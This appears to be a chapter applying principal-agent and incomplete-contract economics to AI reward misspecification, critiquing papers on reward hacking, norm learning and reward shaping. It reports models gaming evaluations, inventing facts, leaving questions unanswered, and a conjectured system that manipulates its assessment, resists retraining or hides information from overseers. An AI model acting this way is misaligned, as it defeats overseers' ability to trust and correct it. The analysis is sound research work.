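A direct test of the model needs a task that the employer doesn't measure but the researcher does. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran such a test in five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and parts for GPS devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced but checked at most 5 percent of the goods and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

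Each worker spent about a day on a bonus scheme and about a day with only a letter of encouragement, in random order. The bonus paid a fixed amount for every unit above an hourly target. Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent.

The direction of the second result is more certain than its size. Both percentages are coefficients from regressions on logarithms. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny constant before taking logs. They report that its size doesn't matter. But the raw average defect rate rose by only a third, from 1.2 to 1.6 percent of possible defects, and that difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

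The effect was also confined to workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29.0 percent and their defects by 97.0 percent. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose by 3.7 percent and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already near their limit. This is plausible, but the researchers did not assign base pay at random, and the two groups worked in different factories on different tasks.

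Earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality. The secrecy of the inspections may explain the difference, because in many of the earlier studies the employer could see the quality of the work. For example, workers who installed car windshields for a piece rate had to replace faulty ones at their own cost. Two of the same researchers had earlier tested a bonus in one of these factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no decline.

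The experiment confirms that workers move effort from an unmeasured task to a rewarded one. But output net of defective work still rose, so a fixed wage may not have been better for the factories. Whether the bonus was worthwhile depends on its cost and on how much damage a faulty clock does.

### Wang and Huang's application to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI, with the developer as principal and the AI system as agent. The system's output has N qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the developer's evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns to each. It acts as if a measured quality had the weight

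λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ,

where wᵢ is how much the developer values the quality, rᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the system's behavior. An unmeasured quality has only the second part, (1 − λ)wᵢ, which corresponds to the unpaid effort in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

Wang and Huang offer five axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny: quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to evaluation, its resources are finite, and tools interact (which they need only for a later result). These axioms are mild, but the weighting formula, which they introduce separately, is much stronger. It assumes that, apart from the evaluation's influence, the system shares the developer's values exactly, and that every measured quality earns a positive reward.

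The formula implies the main result, that every unmeasured quality gets too little effort, as long as every quality gets some. The system spreads its effort until one more unit would bring the same weighted return everywhere. It weights each unmeasured quality at only 1 − λ times its true value and each measured quality at a higher multiple. If an unmeasured quality got its ideal amount of effort or more, the common return would have to be so low that every measured quality got more than its ideal amount, and the total would exceed the budget.

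Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that developers can correct. But they take the reward weights as given, whereas Holmström and Milgrom ask how strong the incentives should be. If the developer in Wang and Huang's model reduced all rewards toward zero, effort would approach the ideal division, much as it does under a fixed wage. The model gives no reason to reward anything, because total effort is fixed and the system already has the right values. Real developers use rewards because training with them makes systems more capable, and the model leaves out that benefit.

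One of the paper's more practical results is also wrong as stated. Wang and Huang define a distortion index, the system's weight on a quality divided by that quality's true value, and suggest that developers compute it before releasing a system. According to Corollary 1(b), a measured quality gets more than its ideal effort whenever its reward exceeds its true value. A counterexample has three qualities that each have a value of 1, with output equal to the square root of effort, a budget of 1 and λ = 0.5. Ideally, each quality gets a third of the effort. The evaluation rewards the first quality at 5 and the second at 1.2, and doesn't measure the third.

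| Quality | Reward | System's weight | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| Second | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| Third | none | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Although the evaluation over-rewards the second quality, that quality still gets far less than a third of the budget, because the first takes most of it. The outcome depends on how a quality's index compares with the others, not on whether it exceeds 1. The ranking is still useful here, as is Wang and Huang's account of sycophancy, in which an evaluation overvalues pleasing answers relative to accurate ones.

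An experiment by a different group supports the general idea but not the claim that every unmeasured quality suffers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models, which are learned scorers that stand in for human judgment. Neither of the two scorers checked facts. One, built on the Qwen model family, gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent books, towns and laws in 97 to 100 percent of tests. The other, built on Llama, gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and models trained against it left 67 to 98 percent of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

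The share of correct answers fell in all four pairings of model and scorer, by 5 or 6 percentage points with the Qwen scorer and by 20 and 33 with the Llama scorer. The models' tendency to adopt a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed, even though neither scorer penalized it, probably because neither gave higher scores for it. This result fits Holmström and Milgrom's C₁₂, which allows some tasks to compete and others not to, better than Wang and Huang's fixed budget, which makes all qualities compete.

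### Tools, coverage and two conjectured regimes

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse as AI systems gain tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who evaluates five qualities per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. As the number of tools grows, coverage tends to zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of that number.

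This follows from the assumptions, but one of them is doubtful. Wang and Huang claim that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality. In their model, however, the system can respond to one number that adds up many rewarded qualities, and if that number gave every quality its true weight, there would be no distortion. An end-to-end test of whether a task succeeded may also reflect many interactions between tools, even if no one has listed them.

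They then cite their main proposition to infer that distortion increases as coverage falls, but the proposition doesn't show this, and the inference can fail even in their own model. Suppose all qualities are equally valuable, output is again the square root of effort, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation rewards each measured quality at its true value. With five evaluated qualities per tool, the system loses 1.1 percent of the attainable value with 10 tools, 3.5 percent with 100 and only 0.5 percent with 1,000. The loss falls because an evaluation that covers almost none of the qualities diverts little effort, and the system's own values guide the rest. The loss can keep growing if developers put larger and larger rewards on the few qualities they measure, so the conclusion again depends on the reward weights that the model takes as given.

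Wang and Huang label the last part of their paper as conjecture. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the system works within a fixed evaluation and shifts effort toward what the evaluation rewards. In the Campbell regime, it also puts effort into making its output harder to assess. They conjecture that a system enters the Campbell regime once its capability passes some threshold, because further effort on quality brings diminishing returns while manipulation brings larger ones. Beyond that point, a more capable system could leave the developer worse off.

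Their partial argument assumes that the returns to manipulation grow with capability, and they have not shown in general that manipulation, once worthwhile, stays worthwhile. The regimes' names fit Campbell's own cases only loosely. The Texarkana contractors, one of his best examples, did nothing to make their test harder to mark, so their case would fall in the Goodhart regime.

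## Incomplete contracts as a model of misspecified AI rewards

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer knows which tasks matter but has trouble measuring some of them. Often a principal can't list what matters, because it depends on circumstances nobody has thought of yet. The ideal would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are usually incomplete, leaving some actions or circumstances unaddressed. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions that the parties presumably intend, such as no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop and no payment if the peas are rotten.

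In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract. They describe reward misspecification as a difference between the reward function a system is given and what the relevant people value. OpenAI's boat-racing reward is one of their examples.

### Why contracts and rewards leave things out

Some gaps in contracts are oversights. Others remain because closing them would take more thought, drafting or enforcement than it is worth. Some matters are non-contractible, meaning they can't be written into an enforceable contract. Hart and Moore (1988) point out in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that the parties may be unable to describe a state of the world in enough detail for a court to verify later that it occurred. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court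 decide once more is known. A party who notices a missing contingency may also keep quiet because raising it would reveal private information.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair these reasons with reasons for misspecified rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody thinks of every contingency | Bounded rationality: the designer overlooks side effects |
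| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design |
| Non-contractible terms | Rewards that no known learning method can implement |
| Planned renegotiation | Planned changes to the reward |
| Planned completion by a third party | Planned completion by a third party |
| Strategic behavior | Hiding information from the learner; a system protecting its reward |

Oversights and drafting costs leave gaps in contracts and reward functions in much the same way. The analogy is looser for non-contractible terms, because a court that can't verify a fact has a different problem from a developer who lacks a learning method. A closer counterpart would be a quality that the developer's evaluation can't detect, such as whether code will be easy to maintain. Renegotiating a contract requires both parties' consent, but a developer can usually change a reward alone. Courts interpret contracts,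 but no comparable institution interprets reward functions, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need one.

They concede that strategic behavior translates less obviously to AI, because designers don't bargain with machines over the reward. In one of their examples, designers hide information from a learning algorithm so that it will work better on unfamiliar data, which has little in common with a party concealing facts in a negotiation. Their other example, a future system that might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward, is closer.

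Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that researchers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating each failure as a mistake. This seems right for a household robot or a general assistant. It is less convincing for narrow tasks such as chess, where a reward for winning leaves little unspecified.

### The dispute over foundations

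Economists have disagreed about whether these reasons explain incomplete contracts. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) complained that most papers in the field invoke transaction costs without deriving their restricted contracts from a model that allows complete ones. They argued that an inability to describe future circumstances need not matter if the parties can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them. The parties could write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later, through a procedure that gives each side a reason to report truthfully.

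Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to provide the missing foundation. In the model, the parties cannot commit themselves not to renegotiate. If the environment is also complex enough, a detailed contract achieves little more than no contract at all.

A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku notes that Maskin and Tirole's procedures do not appear in real economies. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Klein, 2013) recounts that Hart later looked for a psychological explanation. In this account, a contract serves as a reference point, and a seller who feels cheated by the price it produces may deliver shoddy goods. A fixed price can therefore be better than one that changes with circumstances.

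The claim that AI rewards are routinely misspecified doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Maskin and Tirole's procedure requires parties who know what every outcome is worth to them, and a designer who knew that could write most of it into the reward. The economic advice about ownership and control depends more on the answer, because if complete contracts were available, it would hardly matter who owned what. The case for applying that advice to AI therefore depends on contracts being incomplete for reasons that also apply to AI.

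### An agent without aims of its own

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the main objection to their own analogy. A human agent has its own interests and needs an incentive to serve the principal, but an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so its goal should already match the designer's.

They reply that the system's goal comes from the reward function as stated, which may differ from what the designer wants. Once training begins with a faulty reward, each side does well by its own standard, even at the other's expense. They call a system in this position weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system would go further and rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

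The reply justifies treating the designer and the AI system as principal and agent, but it assumes that a trained system pursues the reward it was given. The research on coding models suggests that reward also changes a model's dispositions, and the resulting aims may match neither the reward nor the designer's wishes. The analogy also leaves out a cost that shapes human contracts, because an employer must pay a worker enough to accept the job and its risks, while a developer can raise or lower a reward for free.

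### Ownership, control and renegotiation

When a contract can't settle everything, someone must have authority over the decisions it leaves open. Economists who study incomplete contracts recommend giving ownership to the party whose non-contractible decisions matter more to joint profit. If that party is the agent, the principal can sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of its own decisions.

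Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret "selling the firm" for AI as rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. They suggest that a social network's tagging system might also be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in keeping employees and the absence of bad publicity. An error like the one made by Google's photo-tagging software, which labeled black people as gorillas, would probably lower the system's reward on all four measures.

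In practice, a developer would have to trace a change in revenue or staff turnover back to particular tags, among millions of other causes and perhaps months later. These results are also performance measures that a system could game. A tagging system rewarded for avoiding bad publicity would earn the same reward by making its errors harder to discover. Revenue is also a poor measure of harm to people who are neither customers nor employees. The proposal could still reveal harms that a narrow accuracy score omits, but the company would not have given the system its true objective.

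On control rights, they draw on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish the formal right to decide from the practical ability to do so. An agent who expects a well-informed principal to overrule it has less reason to learn about the problem, so a principal can sometimes get more effort from the agent by staying uninformed. For AI, this suggests that a system's behavior may depend on what it expects its overseers to know, and that it may have a reason to withhold information. Developers would need to measure those expectations and test whether oversight changes performance. Staying uninformed is a bad option for developers, however, because they need to know when to switch the system off.

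Renegotiation is difficult because the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next. A strongly strategic system might resist a better reward unless its designers "bought it out" by giving it enough incentive to accept the change. They would have to plan for this when choosing the original reward, before knowing what was wrong with it. A system that is uncertain about its true reward may be easier to correct, because it can treat human input as useful information. Developers who can retrain a model don't yet need to offer such an incentive, but they must make sure that the model can't interfere with the retraining.

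### Why the box-mover avoids the vase

The paper's central example comes from earlier work by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and learns a route while the room is empty. Later someone puts a vase of water in the way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases.

A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract also didn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to implied terms, which are obligations that law or custom adds to those stated in a contract. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, her reputation may suffer, and she may feel guilty. Both parties know this when they make the agreement. The employer can rely on her to handle vases sensibly, and she can rely on courts and other people not to impose unreasonable duties, such as finishing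 the job after the employer has locked her out.

They want AI systems to do something similar by predicting which actions a community would condemn and assigning those actions a penalty. They reject building in one community's norms because they think this is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They also distinguish their proposal from learning individual preferences, because norms emerge from how a group behaves.

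Their hard cases show why a simple rule is not enough. Suppose the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need. A robot trained to minimize its impact on its surroundings would lose time protecting the vase, though no one would care about it. A rule that ranks lives above property solves this case. But suppose the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. A robot following that rule would break the vase against the wishes of the patients it was trying to help.

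Predicting the community's response works better here only if the people involved form a single community. The patients might condemn the breakage while the medical staff condemn the delay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people can take unclear cases to lawyers and courts, but that doesn't help while patients are waiting. They also want robots to read a society's norms "whatever its content", but some societies punish harmless conduct or tolerate cruelty. A designer would need independent values to decide whose condemnation should count.

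Avoiding wrongdoing also differs from avoiding punishment. A robot that only avoided punishment would break the vase whenever nobody could find out. The paper's better formulation penalizes actions that a community *would* judge wrongful, much as a person can feel guilty about a secret. But a learned predictor of that judgment is another performance measure, and a capable system may find harmful actions that the predictor wrongly classifies as acceptable.

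### Rewards that omit an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) examines how much harm leaving something out of a reward can do. In its model, a person values each of L attributes of the world, but the reward covers only some of them. Limited resources force tradeoffs among the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as possible.

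Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. It falls no further because pushing either below zero would free no resources.

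The theorem covers worse cases, under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then optimizing any fixed reward that increases with the attributes it covers, and omits at least one, eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. The loss can be this large partly because the system optimizes without limit and, unlike the one in Wang and Huang's model, has no goodwill beyond its reward.

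Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two fixes:

- The system could hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in reward would then be a real gain, but the system would have to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.
- The person could update the reward at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes that matter most at the margin. This guarantees improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and leaves the person free to change the reward.

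Combining the two can reach the best possible state. Both assume that the person can tell how much each attribute currently matters, which is hard to do for something like community well-being.

A reward can also do severe damage even when it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where the reward is correct except for a small bonus for reaching a useful intermediate step. The reward for the final goal is twenty times as large, but reaching the goal sends the agent back to a state where it must wait a long time before trying again, so the agent gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step forever.

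### A contract for a language model

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, turn the analogy with contracts into a method for designing rewards. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The reward provider chooses a reward, and the language model then maximizes it minus a penalty for departing from its original behavior. The penalty keeps the model fluent but also preserves its biases. The model's probability of giving answer y becomes proportional to

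ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ρ is the original probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral answer the other 10 percent. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. With β = 1, rewarding the answers at exactly those values raises the neutral share to only 23 percent, for an average utility of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69 percent and the utility to 1.69. The best rewards therefore differ from the user's valuations, even though the provider knows those valuations perfectly.

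When rewards must lie between 0 and a cap B, the best scheme gives a reward of B to answers whose utility is above the resulting model's average and 0 to those below it. The cap reduces reward hacking by limiting how far the model can move. The researchers used a smoother version of this scheme to steer two models of about 8 billion parameters as they generated text. It earned the highest average reward in every setting they reported, for example 3.40 against 3.26 for one standard method. GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those of the unshaped methods in about 67 percent of comparisons. This advantage is modest because ties count as successes, so two identical methods would score above 50 percent.

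Wang and colleagues describe Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2019 paper as mostly a conceptual framework and their own method as implementable. But their method treats a learned model of the user's preferences as the true objective. It corrects for the biases of the original model but does not address values that the preference model leaves out, which was the problem the 2019 paper started from.

### Systems that read norms

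Other researchers have tried to supply the missing terms. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that a system could identify norms by looking for collective behavior that individual desires don't explain, as when people wait in line although each would rather go first. *Normative active inference* (2025) proposes agents whose preferences change with the legal context, and supports the idea with a simulation. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach. A system would apply a stored rule in routine cases and simulate a negotiation when the stakes justified the extra computation, as they probably would for the sacred vase.

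Hadfield has since studied what she calls normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behavior caused them and adjust. She and her colleagues tested it with arbitrary norms that models could not have learned in training. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model enters a simulated café or shop where everyone follows a hidden rule, such as which door to use. A red mark appears on anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the researchers test whether the model can complete new tasks without a violation.

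The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3 percent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 percent, but 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was inferring the norm. The models learned mostly from their own violations, so a box-mover that learned this way might have to break a vase before learning to avoid them. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a false belief despite 173 moves by others that contradicted it, and dropped the belief only after it was penalized itself.

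*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found a different failure. An AI system joined a debate whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. The systems tested copied members' personal habits along with the norm. When the study limited answers to 200 words and gave members wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet, task accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply. Young children, by contrast, copy more selectively when copying has a downside.

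The results of the two experiments partly conflict. When Li and colleagues gave all the background characters an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm. But they tested this only on eight norms that the model had already mastered, and their red marks identified the offender at the moment of the offense. The debaters refused to respond, which is much harder to interpret.

### Whether language models already supply implied terms

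Neither experiment tests the vase example, because vases are familiar. Current language models are trained on vast amounts of text about what people mind, and many developers also train them on written principles. In Constitutional AI, as Levine and colleagues describe it, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of principles. Developers then train the model on the revisions, and later on a reward based on further judgments against the same list.

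There is some reason to expect this to work. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that an optimizer facing explicit rules tends to go right up to the limit of what they allow, as a company does with the law. Neural networks can learn intuitive knowledge that no short list of rules captures, so a learned sense of what is acceptable could cover cases the list omits. GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.7 percent also shows that a capable model can usually follow even a strange norm once it is stated. Gray Swan found almost no cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that some models respect limits even when their tasks don't reward them for it, at least under test.

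Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell are more pessimistic. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they argue that constitutions and law-following AI treat norms as static, and that any attempt to encode norms "will almost surely fail". That claim goes beyond the evidence, since a written principle can require a model to find out and respect local custom. Results from *NormGym* do suggest that models would often get the custom wrong. Training improved a small model only from 0 to 13.7 percent on unfamiliar norms, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

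METR's experiment with prompts is stronger evidence against relying on implied terms. The model still gamed its task when the prompt made the implied term explicit by asking it to use only methods the designer likely intended, so it had information about what people wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had asked for systems that can predict condemnation and also give it weight in their decisions. Current models can often do the first for familiar norms, but training that rewards a shortcut can still prevent the second.
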